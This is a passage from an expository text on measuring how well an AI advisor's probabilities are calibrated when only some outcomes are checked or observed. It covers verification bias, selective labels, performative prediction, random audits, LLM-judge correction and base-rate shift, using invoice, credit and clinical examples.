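In *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022) simulated a perfectly calibrated medical model on sets of 10,000 patients and hid some of the outcomes in five ways. They measured discrimination with the AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. The model's true AUROC was 0.84.

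| Outcomes more likely to be known | Apparent AUROC | Apparent calibration |
|---|---|---|
| None (pure chance) | 0.84 | Correct |
| Cases that are hard to predict | 0.68 | Correct |
| Cases that are easy to predict | 0.91 | Correct |
| Patients without the condition | 0.84 | Probabilities look too high |
| Patients with the condition | 0.84 | Probabilities look too low |

A department that checks only the claims its AI advisor rates near 50% will underestimate the advisor's discrimination, which is how well its confidence separates true claims from false ones. The department can still learn whether those claims come true half the time. If whether a claim came true affects whether people check it, discrimination looks right but calibration looks wrong.

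Calibration looked wrong for the invoices even though buyers chose them by contract size, not by outcome. This seems to contradict the table, but Corbin and colleagues' model already accounted for everything that affected the selection, whereas the advisor didn't use contract size and gave every invoice 80%. De Groot and colleagues make the same point about medical tests. The share of positive results that are correct stays unbiased if doctors choose which patients to check using only the test result, but not if they also use other information. A department can't assume that its advisor has used everything the buyers know, so it should expect both halves of the scorecard to be wrong.

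### When the outcome triggers the check

Now suppose buyers open the files mainly when a project goes over budget, which happens more often when an invoice is wrong. They check 60% of the false claims and 10% of the true ones, whatever the size of the contract. They therefore check 120 false claims and 80 true ones, so 40% of the checked claims in the log are true.

Weighting by contract size hardly helps. Buyers checked 60 of the 200 large contracts and found 12 true claims, and checked 140 of the 800 small ones and found 68. Weighting these results gives 43%, far below 80%. Also weighting by supplier, month or any other recorded feature wouldn't solve the problem, because even among otherwise identical invoices, buyers are six times as likely to check a false claim as a true one.

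If buyers check a share $a$ of the true claims and a share $b$ of the false ones, the odds in the log are

$$\frac{r}{1-r}=\frac{q}{1-q}\times\frac{a}{b},$$

where $q$ is the real share of true claims and $r$ the share in the log. Here the real odds are 4 to 1, and dividing them by six gives 2 to 3, or 40%. Anyone who knew the ratio of six could reverse the calculation. Corbin and colleagues did recover the right calibration by weighting, but only because they had set the probabilities themselves. The log can't supply the ratio, since it has no outcomes for the unchecked claims. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, counts 48 statistical methods for correcting verification bias and classifies them partly by whether they assume that recorded information explains who was tested. As de Groot and colleagues point out, nobody can test that assumption with the data at hand.

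The formula still helps a manager judge how wrong the log could be. A manager who sees 40% in the log can ask whether buyers might be six times as likely to check a bad invoice as a good one. That is quite plausible if buyers open files only after a complaint, in which case the log is very weak evidence against the advisor.

The error can also flatter. Bauer (2026), in *Insuring the Fallback*, models professional firms whose staff are supposed to catch an AI system's mistakes. The public record includes every mistake they catch, but a missed one appears only if somebody can prove it. In Bauer's example, staff catch 83.8% of the mistakes, while the record shows 89.6%. That gap corresponds to recording 60% of the failures. If $\varphi$ is the share of failures that reach the record, and $z$ the recorded success rate, the true rate is

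$$\frac{\varphi z}{1-(1-\varphi)z}.$$

This is the odds formula for the case where every success is recorded. The model is theoretical, and a real firm would have to find out $\varphi$ before using it. Bauer also warns that correcting the record doesn't by itself give the firm a reason to report honestly. Inside a company, a team that writes up its successes and quietly drops its failures produces the same kind of record.

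### What clinical AI shows about the size of the bias

Corbin and colleagues also used records from Stanford's hospitals and clinics to train three models to predict whether common laboratory tests, such as a sodium test, would give an abnormal result. In a simulated deployment, an alert told doctors to skip a test when the model's prediction was nearly certain, so nobody would learn whether that prediction was right. The remaining tests were those with less certain predictions, and the AUROC calculated from them alone was up to 20% too low. A hospital that relied on this figure might have shut down a model that was working as intended.

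When only some claims are checked, an advisor can do well on those and worse than chance on the rest. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three AI models on electrocardiograms (ECGs) from emergency patients who then had a cardiac catheterization, an invasive examination of the heart. The models predicted fairly well which of these patients would get a stent or bypass, with AUROCs between 0.740 and 0.770. But most emergency patients don't have this examination. Among those untested patients, the models ranked the risk of a major cardiac event within 30 days worse than chance, with AUROCs between 0.381 and 0.478.

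The two results measure different outcomes, because nobody knows which of the untested patients needed a stent. That difference alone is unlikely to explain the reversal, because another model, trained on a kind of heart attack that shows clearly on an ECG, reached 0.709 for the same 30-day events in the same patients.

Schubert and colleagues offer a more likely explanation. Doctors send a patient with a normal ECG for catheterization only if something else alarms them, such as the symptoms or a blood test. Tested patients with normal ECGs are therefore often seriously ill, and a model given only the ECG learns to treat a normal one as a bad sign. In a simulation, weighting by the information available to the model did not prevent the reversal, but weighting by the true chance of being tested, including what only the doctors knew, restored a useful ranking.

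Buyers can create the same pattern. If they check a tidy invoice only after hearing a rumor about the supplier, the tidy invoices in the log will be wrong more often than tidy invoices in general. An advisor trained on that log could start to distrust tidy invoices. The claim log should record why someone checked a claim, even if it's just "heard something on the phone". But a reason noted only for checked claims doesn't show how many unchecked claims had the same warning sign, so it can't replace a random sample.

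### Random audits

With a random audit, the department doesn't have to guess why buyers checked some claims and not others. Software picks claims at random, and buyers must check every claim it picks. A claim's outcome can't affect whether it is selected, and the department knows each claim's probability of selection because it set that probability.

Fifty claims drawn at random from the 1,000 would give an estimate with a standard error of

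$$\sqrt{0.8\times0.2/50}\approx0.057,$$

or about six percentage points. That is about 25 hours of work. The 95% interval extends roughly 11 points either way, so the audit could easily show that the log's 40% is wrong, though not whether the true figure is 80% or 75%.

The department can do better with the same 50 checks. It already knows the outcomes of the 200 claims that buyers checked after budget overruns, of which 40% were true. It therefore needs to sample only the other 800, of which 90% are true. An audit of these would give on average

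$$0.2\times40\%+0.8\times90\%=80\%,$$

with a standard error of about 3.4 points. The biased checks are then useful after all, as long as they stand only for themselves.

A random sample can include a larger share of some groups of claims than of others. If the department draws its 50 checks in proportion to the number of contracts, it gets ten large and 40 small ones. The standard error is then 5.5 points overall but 15.5 points for large contracts, where a mistake costs most. Drawing 25 of each cuts the standard error for large contracts to 9.8 points and raises the overall figure only to 6.0. Claims with uncertain outcomes should also get more checks, since it takes few checks to establish that nearly everything in a group is true. Every group should still get some, because any number of mistakes could go unnoticed in a group without checks.

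Corbin and colleagues built such an audit into their laboratory alerts. The software withheld a random 5% of the alerts so that doctors would order those tests as usual, and the researchers counted each of these results twenty times. The weighted AUROC matched the true one. The estimate became less precise as the share of withheld alerts fell, because there were fewer results and each represented more tests.

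The audit must also check every claim against the same kind of evidence. De Groot and colleagues reexamined a study of elbow injuries in which patients who failed a simple arm-straightening test were to have an X-ray, while those who passed got a phone call a week or so later. By accident, 181 of those who passed were X-rayed too. After using these X-rays to correct the results, de Groot and colleagues found that the test was less reliable at ruling out fractures than the study had reported and fell short of the 97% target. A department that checks large invoices against the contract, but small ones only against the supplier's own statement, risks the same mistake. It should at least report the two sets of results separately.

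### Bounds for the claims nobody checked

Without an audit, the department can still calculate the lowest and highest possible share of claims that are true. In the example where buyers chose by contract size, they checked 260 claims and found 176 true. If all 740 unchecked claims were false, 17.6% of the 1,000 would be true. If they were all true, 91.6% would be. The range is always as wide as the unchecked share, here 74 percentage points, and calculating it requires no assumptions about why buyers checked the claims they did.

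A range that wide is almost useless for judging the advisor's overall calibration, but the range for part of the log can be narrow enough to be decisive. Buyers checked 180 of the 200 claims about large contracts and found 108 true, so between 54% and 64% of those claims are true. The advisor's 80% was too high for these contracts, even if all 20 unchecked claims are true. For small contracts, the range is 8.5% to 98.5%. Checking nearly every claim in a small, expensive category can therefore settle a question that a larger number of scattered checks would leave open.

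Bounds also help with gaps in an audit. If the buyers can't find the contracts for five of 50 randomly chosen invoices, the audit result has a range of ten percentage points on top of its sampling error. Leaving those five out would be a mistake if contracts tend to go missing on the worst-run projects. The unscored predictions at Open Philanthropy left a similar but much larger gap.

### Combining a small audit with AI verdicts

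An AI system could compare all 1,000 invoices with their contracts in an afternoon. Its verdicts would have errors of their own, but the department can measure those errors in a random audit and subtract them. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. In the simplest version, which Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, set out for yes-or-no verdicts, the estimate is

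$$\hat q=\underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat y_i}_{\text{AI verdicts on unaudited claims}}-\underbrace{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\hat y_j-y_j)}_{\text{average AI error in the audit}}$$

Here $\hat y$ is the AI's verdict on a claim (1 for true, 0 for false), $y$ is the outcome a person found, $m$ is the number of audited claims, and $n$ is the number of unaudited claims.

Suppose the AI judge recognizes every true claim but also accepts half of the false ones, because it overlooks surcharges in the small print. It would mark about 90% of the claims as true. The department audits 100 claims at random and finds that 80 are true, but the AI marked 90 of them as true. The AI's overestimate is therefore ten points, and subtracting it from 90% gives a corrected estimate of 80%. The standard error is 3.2 points, compared with 4.0 for the 100 audited claims alone. Without the AI, the department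 would need about 160 audited claims for the same precision.

How much work the AI saves depends on how closely its verdicts follow the truth. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, use both AI and human scores to compare translation systems. They show that the share of human checks saved is roughly the square of the correlation between the two sets of scores, provided that the AI scores far outnumber the human ones and the method weights the AI scores optimally. In the invoice example the correlation is 0.67, so the AI could save at most about 44% of the checks. With a correlation of 0.3, it would save only 9%. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas and software for working out how many human checks a study needs.

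Chen and colleagues tested the method on real votes from a website where people compare two chatbots' answers. They used about 10% of the votes, some 40 to 50 per comparison, to correct the verdicts of two AI judges. Intervals calculated from the uncorrected verdicts should have contained the true result 90% of the time, but in three of the six cases they never did. The corrected intervals contained it close to 90% of the time. However, they were 27 to 30 percentage points wide, while the human votes alone would have given intervals about 25 points wide by the usual formula. The correction therefore made the intervals more reliable, but these AI judges were too inaccurate to reduce the number of human votes needed.

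The correction works only if the audited claims are a random sample. If buyers audit the verdicts that look suspicious, the audit reintroduces verification bias. Most of these methods also assume that earlier results don't influence which claims people check next, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), although newer ones allow for this. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) points out that an AI judge may do very well on most claims but fail on a particular group. An overall correction can hide such a failure, so the audit should cover large and small contracts separately here too.

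Reusing an old audit is riskier still. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had AI judges grade the answers of two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, to biology questions. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. But when Fiedler measured a judge's error rates on one model's answers and applied them to both, the corrected results put Gemma 33 points behind with one judge and 22 with the other. Both intervals excluded zero, so a reader would have been confident that the wrong model was better. The judges were much worse at grading Gemma than Qwen, and they accepted many of Gemma's wrong answers.

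Separate audits for each model, combined with a refined version of prediction-powered inference, got the direction right but put Gemma's lead at 13 to 15 points. Fiedler therefore recommends reporting how good the judge is before relying on any correction. The measure, which Peirce applied to Finley's tornado forecasts, is here the share of true claims the judge accepts minus the share of false claims it accepts. The invoice judge scores 0.5, while the biology judges scored only 0.09 and 0.18 on Gemma's answers. A department that replaces its advisor should measure this again on the new advisor's claims, even if it keeps the same AI judge.

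## What if the decision changes or removes the outcome?

The invoices in the last examples were right or wrong whether or not anybody checked them, but some decisions remove the outcome needed to check a prediction. If a company refuses to sell to a customer on credit, nobody learns whether the customer would have paid. Other decisions change the outcome. If a buyer acts on a warning and prevents the delay, the warning looks like a false alarm. Some claims concern an option that nobody chose, such as how the second foundry would have done with an order that went to the first.

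### Outcomes that never exist

Researchers use the term selective labels for outcomes that exist only when people make a particular decision. Lenders see repayment only for the loans they approve, and employers see job performance only for the people they hire.

Suppose 1,000 customers with identical files ask to buy on credit, and an AI advisor gives each a 20% chance of not paying. On the phone, 200 of them sound evasive. Of these, 60% would not pay, compared with 10% of the other 800. In total, 120 + 80 = 200 customers would not pay, so the advisor's 20% is exactly right. The credit officer refuses the evasive customers without recording why, and accepts the rest. Of the 800 accepted customers, 80 don't pay, so the log shows a nonpayment rate of 10% and the advisor looks far too pessimistic.

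Weighting by recorded information can correct for selective checking, but it doesn't help here because the files are identical. Each accepted customer counts as 1.25 customers, and the rate stays at 10%. Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, explain that a correction has to adjust for everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome, which is impossible when a factor is missing from the data. The company can still calculate that between 8% and 28% of all 1,000 customers would not have paid, depending on what the 200 refused customers would have done. But if it believed the 10% and started accepting everyone, it would have twice as many unpaid accounts as it expected.

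Some cases can't be scored because everybody refuses them. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, give the example of New Hampshire, where people arrested for murder may be ineligible for bail. They suggest training a model to treat a case as a failure if experts almost always refuse cases of that kind. This assumes that experts who agree are right. When they tried it on calls to a child abuse hotline, it made little difference to measured performance, probably because there were only a few calls that staff were almost certain to dismiss. In a claim log, the method would score the advisor on whether it agrees with the staff.

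The missing cases also matter to regulators because the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) warn that accuracy calculated only from observed outcomes may be overstated where it matters most. This could happen, for example, if people whom judges refused bail would not have reoffended.

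### Comparing strict and lenient decision-makers

If several people decide similar cases, a lenient decision-maker will have outcomes for cases that a strict one would have refused. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method called contraction that uses this.

Suppose two credit officers each get 1,000 customers at random. The lenient officer accepts 900, of whom 90 don't pay. The strict one accepts 800, of whom 64 don't pay. To test the advisor, an analyst ranks the lenient officer's 900 accepted customers by the advisor's stated risk and removes the riskiest 100. If 45 of those 100 didn't pay, the advisor's choices would have led to 45 unpaid accounts among the remaining 800, compared with 64 for the strict officer at the same acceptance rate. The analyst removes only customers whose outcomes are known, so he or she doesn't have to guess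 whether refused customers would have paid.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) made this kind of comparison in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, using records of 758,027 people arrested in New York City. They trained a conventional statistical model to predict who would miss a court date if released. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants, and the next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer. If this second group had jailed defendants in order of predicted risk, all the additional people they jailed would have come from the riskiest 12%, but only about a third did. Compared with the most lenient fifth, the stricter judges jailed 13 percentage points more of their defendants and reduced missed court dates by 18.7%. Jailing the same number in order of predicted risk would have reduced missed court dates by 32.9%.

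The method needs cases to reach decision-makers more or less at random. In New York, a defendant's judge depended largely on who was working that day. But in a company, the difficult customers may all go to the most experienced officer. *Leniency Designs* (2025), a manual for related methods, adds that the choice of decision-maker must affect the outcome only through the decision. A lenient officer who also phones customers to remind them to pay would break this condition.

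Contraction also fails if decision-makers differ in skill as well as leniency. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* has an invented example in which judges hear 1,000 cases, 600 against negligent people and 400 against careful ones. One judge finds 59% of them liable and another finds 51%, so the second looks slightly more lenient. But the first clears only 30 negligent people, while the second clears 270. An analyst using contraction would start with the 490 people the second judge cleared and remove 80 to match the first judge's 410. Even a perfect advisor would leave 190 negligent people in the group, so it would look much worse than the first judge.

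Decision-makers' unrecorded information may matter less than they think. Kleinberg and colleagues trained another model to predict the judges' decisions from the case files. Releasing defendants in the order this model suggested worked much better than what the judges did, so whatever else influenced the judges seems to have been mostly noise. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90% of bail judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it. These results are about judges, though, and a buyer who has dealt with a supplier for ten years may well know something useful that isn't in the files.

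A larger limitation for a scorecard is that contraction tests how well an advisor ranks cases, not whether its probabilities are right. Suppose a more lenient officer had accepted half of the evasive customers in the earlier example. This officer would have 900 customers and 140 unpaid accounts, or 100 more customers and 60 more unpaid accounts than the strict officer. The comparison gives a nonpayment rate of 60% for the customers on whom the officers differ, but the advisor's 20% was for all customers. Chen, Li and Mao show that the two rates match only under a condition they consider too strong, roughly that borderline customers are no riskier than the rest. Without that condition, they calculate bounds on the overall rate. Here, the lenient officer's record narrows the range from 8–28% to 14–24%.

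### Warnings that change the outcome

An advisor's predictions can also affect the outcomes they predict. Researchers call this performative prediction. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, give the example of a patient whose high predicted risk of a disease leads to early treatment, which prevents the disease.

Suppose the purchasing advisor gives each of 100 orders a 60% chance of arriving late, and 60 of them would be late if nobody did anything. The buyers have time to visit the suppliers of only half the orders, and a visit halves the risk. Of the 50 orders they leave alone, 30 arrive late. Of the 50 they act on, 15 do. In total 45 orders are late, so a perfectly calibrated warning seems to come true only 45% of the time. In general, if buyers act on a share $a$ of the warnings and their action removes a fraction $r$ of the risk,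 a true probability $p$ appears in the log as

$$p(1-ar)=0.6\,(1-0.5\times0.5)=0.45.$$

Recalibrating the advisor to 45% would make things worse. Suppose a visit costs $2,500 and a late order costs $10,000. A visit is worth making if the chance of lateness exceeds 50%. At 60%, it saves $3,000 on average before its own cost, but at 45% it would seem to save only $2,250. Buyers who saw the corrected figure would stop visiting, 60% of the orders would arrive late, and the next recalibration would raise the figure to 60% again. According to Valdrighi and colleagues, earlier research proved that repeated retraining settles down if outcomes respond mildly enough to changes in the model. Here the response is abrupt, because all the visits stop at once when the figure falls below 50%. Valdrighi and colleagues also show that the guarantee can fail if the model learns only from accepted cases.

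Splitting the record by what the buyers did fixes this if they chose which orders to act on without regard to risk. But suppose half of the 100 orders have an 80% chance of being late and half have a 40% chance. The buyers can tell which are which from phone calls that the advisor has no access to. The advisor's 60% is still right on average. The buyers visit the suppliers of the 50 riskier orders, and each visit cuts the risk from 80% to 40%.

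| How buyers chose which orders to act on | Late among those acted on | Late among those left alone | Late overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 15 of 50 (30%) | 30 of 50 (60%) | 45% |
| Worst orders first | 20 of 50 (40%) | 20 of 50 (40%) | 40% |

In the first row, the orders that buyers left alone confirm the advisor's 60%. In the second row, the advisor looks 20 points too pessimistic about the orders left alone, and the visits seem useless even though they prevented 20 delays. Recording the reason for each visit would help only if buyers had left some equally risky orders alone. They didn't, so the log can't show how often an 80% order is late without a visit.

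Advice can also cause the outcome it predicts. When doctors expect that a comatose patient will not recover, they may withdraw life support, and the patient's death then seems to confirm the prediction. Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, argue that doctors who learn from such cases can become too pessimistic. Similarly, a supplier that an advisor calls unreliable may seem to confirm that judgment if buyers respond by giving it only small rush orders that nobody could deliver on time.

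### Asking for a probability under each option

Many recommendations compare two options, and the company can choose only one. If the advisor recommends moving an order and the buyer moves it, nobody will see whether it would have been late at the first foundry. The department can log a conditional claim for each option before the decision, then score the claim for whichever option the buyer chooses. For example, the advisor might say that an order has a 60% chance of being late without a visit and a 30% chance with one.

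This takes little effort, and it stops a successful visit from counting as a false alarm. If buyers choose which orders to visit at random, both claims match the log in the table. If they visit the worst orders first, both claims look wrong, because 40% of the orders are late with or without a visit.

The reverse error is more dangerous. An advisor that had learned from this log might give 40% for both options. It would look perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts would imply that visits do nothing. Its probabilities would correctly describe what happens to the orders that buyers decide to visit, but buyers need to know what a visit changes. In the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier test, AI systems also did worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

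### Leaving some choices to chance

If the department flips a coin to decide which orders get a visit, the two groups differ only by chance apart from the visits, so it can trust the comparison. With the usual error rates, it would need about 42 orders in each group to detect a fall from 60% to 30%, and almost 390 in each to detect a fall from 60% to 50%.

Choosing at random costs little when the options have similar expected costs. If an order has a 52% chance of being late, skipping the visit costs only $100 on average. But choosing at random only for orders near 50% doesn't test the advisor's claims at 90%, where each skipped visit costs $2,000. For orders at 90%, the department could skip one visit in 20 at random, which also costs an average of $100 an order, and count each skipped order 20 times.

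The same approach can recover missing outcomes. If the company in the credit example accepted a random 50 of the 200 customers it would have refused, about 30 would not pay, and the company would lose money on those accounts. It could then estimate that 60% of the refused group and 20% of all customers would not have paid, with a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points for the overall figure.

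A department can also hide a random share of the warnings from its buyers, as Corbin and colleagues did with their alerts about laboratory tests. A hidden warning can't change the outcome, although buyers may still act on other information.

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes two such experiments in public services. In a six-year randomized trial at Georgia State University, an advising program that used student data raised graduation rates by seven percentage points. In an employment service, researchers randomly gave some caseworkers a tool that suggested the best program for each jobseeker, but the caseworkers mostly ignored it, so the trial couldn't show whether the suggestions were good. The Georgia trial showed that the program helped students, which is more useful to know than its calibration, but it didn't measure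 calibration. If the program warned that certain students would drop out and then kept them enrolled, its warnings would have looked less accurate.

Many decisions are too serious to make at random, such as a board's decision on a merger or a hospital's decision on life support.

### Asking experts what would have happened

Elmer and colleagues tried to fill in such missing outcomes with expert judgment. Of 2,391 patients at one hospital who were comatose after being resuscitated from cardiac arrest, 1,431 died in circumstances that left their chances of recovery unknown. Most died after doctors withdrew life support, and the rest of organ failure or another cardiac arrest. A group of three or four specialists, from a pool of 38, reviewed each case by video. Each specialist then independently estimated the chance that the patient would have woken up and left the hospital alive if treatment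 had continued.

In 64% of the cases, at least one specialist put the chance at 1% or more. But in 48%, the specialists disagreed about whether it reached 1%, a level that matters to doctors deciding whether to continue. The specialists spent 1,032 hours on the reviews, or roughly 40 minutes a case.

Two checks were encouraging. When specialists saw 34 of the cases again at least a year later, they typically gave the same answer. The researchers also mixed in 30 patients who had recovered, and the typical estimate for them was the highest on the scale, above 50%. That was a fairly easy test, because the specialists saw information up to the patients' discharge. It also included no patients known not to have recovered despite full treatment, so it can't show how often specialists see a chance of recovery where there is none. For the patients who died, the specialists knew about the death when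 they made their estimates, and there is no way to check whether those estimates were right.

*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used these estimates to examine small prediction models. It scored the models separately on 1,068 patients with known outcomes and 1,429 without.

| | Discrimination (AUROC), known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Average gap from experts, unknown outcomes |
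|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 41 points |
| Trained to follow the experts closely | 0.884 | 0.407 | 5 points |

The two models looked equally good on discrimination alone. The first did much better on known outcomes, but it gave the other patients far higher chances of recovery than the experts did. One likely reason is that 68% of the patients with known outcomes had recovered, so the model learned from a group that was much healthier than the rest. The second model's Brier score was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always predicting 50%. Shen and colleagues don't treat the experts' guesses as the truth, so they don't call either model better.

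A company could use a panel in the same way for its most important refusals. The panel should not see the advisor's probability, and some of its cases should have known outcomes, both good and bad, so that the company can measure the panel's errors. The company should record the verdicts in a separate column of the log because they are opinions rather than observed outcomes.

### Scoring against other forecasters

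A cheaper method is to compare the advisor with other forecasters who answer the same question independently. Let $p$ be the advisor's probability, $q$ the true chance and $m$ the average of the other forecasts. If $m$ is right on average, the expected squared gap is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(p-m)^2\right]=(p-q)^2+\operatorname{Var}(m).$$

The last term is the same for every advisor, so the advisor closest to the true chance still gets the best expected score, even though nobody learns the outcome. Suppose the true chance is 60%, one advisor says 60% and another says 80%. If the other forecasters' average is typically off by ten points in either direction, the first advisor can expect a score of 0.01 and the second a score of 0.05.

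The weakness is the assumption that $m$ is right on average. If the other forecasters are AI models that read the same misleading supplier email and all answer 80%, the advisor that was right scores 0.04 and the one that was wrong scores 0, the best possible score. Forecasters who know the scoring method can also score well by giving a predictable answer, such as 50%, to every question.

Shen and colleagues' results show that agreement can mislead even when the other forecasters are human experts. Their second model came within five points of the experts partly by giving nearly every patient a low chance of recovery, including patients who had recovered and patients to whom every expert gave a chance of at least about 1%.

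A department can test this method on claims that settle. If scores based on other forecasters' predictions rank its advisors in the same order as Brier scores based on actual outcomes, the department has some reason to trust them on similar claims that can't settle. That match isn't a reason to trust them on very different questions, where the forecasters may share other mistakes.

### Advice that stays unscorable

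Some advice can't be tested. If an advisor says that buying a rival would have doubled profits and the company didn't buy it, the company will never see the outcome, and it has no similar cases on which to try both options. Advice about a supplier that failed a safety inspection is also untestable if no buyer would place even a trial order with it. And while a department can learn that visits halve the risk of delay across many orders, it can't learn whether a particular visit prevented a delay.

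The log should mark such advice as unscorable. A good record on delivery forecasts is little reason to trust an advisor's opinion of an acquisition. Part of the reasoning behind the advice may still be testable. If the case for buying a rival pump maker depends on a growing market, the board can ask the advisor for the chance that pump sales across the industry will rise by at least 5% next year. The board can check that forecast whether or not the company buys the rival.

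## Has the advisor changed, or have the cases?

Even when every outcome is known and nobody has altered it, a score can change for reasons unrelated to the advisor. Suppose an advisor forecasts the base rate of late delivery for every order. In a year when 20% of orders are late, its Brier score is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If suppliers become more punctual and only 10% are late the next year, the advisor forecasts 10% and scores 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The score has improved by almost half, but the advisor's skill relative to the base rate is zero in both years, so it still can't help a buyer decide which supplier to call.

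### Four kinds of change

Suppose a better advisor gives each of 1,000 orders either a 60% or a 10% chance of being late, and that it was perfectly calibrated last year. The table shows what its log might look like this year after each of four changes.

| | Orders given 60% | Of these, late | Orders given 10% | Of these, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 200 | 120 (60%) | 800 | 80 (10%) |
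| Case mix: the department buys fewer castings | 100 | 60 (60%) | 900 | 90 (10%) |
| Base rate: suppliers become more punctual | 150 | 60 (40%) | 850 | 40 (4.7%) |
| Link between evidence and outcome: some suppliers hide their problems | 200 | 120 (60%) | 800 | 200 (25%) |
| Advisor: the vendor updates the model | 400 | 160 (40%) | 600 | 40 (6.7%) |

If only the case mix changes, the advisor is still calibrated and needs no correction, but its scores change. The Brier score improves from 0.12 to 0.105, while discrimination, measured by the AUROC with ties counting half, falls from 0.75 to 0.68 because the orders are now more alike and harder to tell apart. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes the same effect in 104 models of cardiovascular disease. The median AUROC was 0.76 on the data used to develop the models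 and 0.64 on new patients. About a third of that drop occurred because the new patients were more like one another.

A change in the base rate has the opposite pattern. The AUROC stays at 0.75, but both stated probabilities are now too high.

After the vendor's update, orders rated at 60% are late 40% of the time, the same rate as when suppliers became more punctual. A manager can't tell from that rate alone whether the suppliers or the advisor changed. The total number of late orders helps here, because it was 200 after the update and 100 when suppliers became more punctual. In practice, though, both often change at once, and then no single figure can separate the two effects.

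### Correcting for a new base rate

If only the base rate has changed, a short formula repairs the probabilities. It uses odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If $b$ is the old base rate, $b'$ the new one and $p$ the stated probability, the corrected probability $p'$ satisfies

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{b'/(1-b')}{b/(1-b)}.$$

A 60% claim has odds of 1.5. A base rate of 20% has odds of 0.25, and one of 10% has odds of 0.111. The corrected odds are 1.5 × 0.111 / 0.25 = 0.667, which is a probability of 40%, as in the table.

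The formula assumes that orders that turn out late look the same beforehand as late orders did in the past, and that the same is true of punctual orders. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2019) gives the example of an epidemic. More people have the disease, so a person with symptoms is more likely to have it, but the disease causes the same symptoms as before.

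The assumption is wrong when the case mix changes. After the department bought fewer castings, the share of late orders fell from 20% to 15%. Putting the new share into the formula would lower the 60% claims to 51%, although 60% of those orders are still late.

### Estimating the base rate before outcomes arrive

A department that knows last quarter's late-delivery rate can use it as the base rate. During the blind period it may have only the advisor's new probabilities, but under the same assumption it can estimate the base rate from them. Last year the advisor gave a probability of 60% to 60% of the late orders and to 10% of the punctual ones. If the new base rate is $b'$, the advisor should give that probability to a share $0.6b'+0.1(1-b')$ of all orders. It now does so for 15% of them, so $b'$ must be 10%.

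Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, proposed a method that also works when an advisor uses many different probabilities. It starts with the old base rate, corrects every probability with the formula, takes their average as the new base rate, and repeats. In the example, the estimated base rate goes from 20% to 17.5%, 15.7%, and 14.4%, and eventually settles at 10%.

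Real estimates are less exact. Saerens and colleagues trained a small neural network on data in which half the cases belonged to one class, then gave it sets of 1,000 cases with other proportions. When that class's true share was 10%, their method estimated 14.7% on average, and the older method of solving for the share directly estimated 18.1%. Correcting with their estimate still raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% possible with the true share. Their test for a change in the base rate was significant in all ten runs at each of the eight altered proportions, and in none when the proportion was unchanged.

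An error of that size can still matter to a buyer. If the estimate is 14.7% instead of 10%, the 60% claim becomes 51% rather than 40%. In the earlier example, visiting a supplier is worthwhile only above 50%, so the buyer would make a visit that costs more than it saves.

The probabilities must also be calibrated for the old base rate before anyone uses them this way. Alexandari and colleagues found that the method of Saerens and colleagues outperformed newer methods, but only after recalibration had removed any general tendency for the probabilities to be too high or too low. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) proposes a method that needs only the most likely answer to be right after the correction, not every probability to be exact. The method gave better estimates in tests on two standard image datasets.

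Checking the assumption requires outcomes. If the department had simply bought fewer castings, the share of orders rated at 60% would also fall to 15%, but the base rate would be 17.5%, not 10%. Outcomes for about 47 of the orders rated at 60% would usually be enough to tell whether 40% or 60% of such orders are late.

### Recalibrating from past records

The base-rate correction changes all the odds by the same factor. A more general recalibration rule also changes how far the probabilities lie from 50%:

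$$\text{new odds}=A\times(\text{stated odds})^{b}$$

Here $A$ sets the general level and the exponent $b$, which is not the base rate, sets the spread. The department picks the two values that would have given the past claims the best logarithmic score. If $A$ is 1 and $b$ is 0.5, the odds for a stated 90% fall from 9 to 3, so it becomes 75%, while 50% stays at 50%. The Canadian remapping used the same formula with $b$ at 2.2, because those analysts were too cautious.

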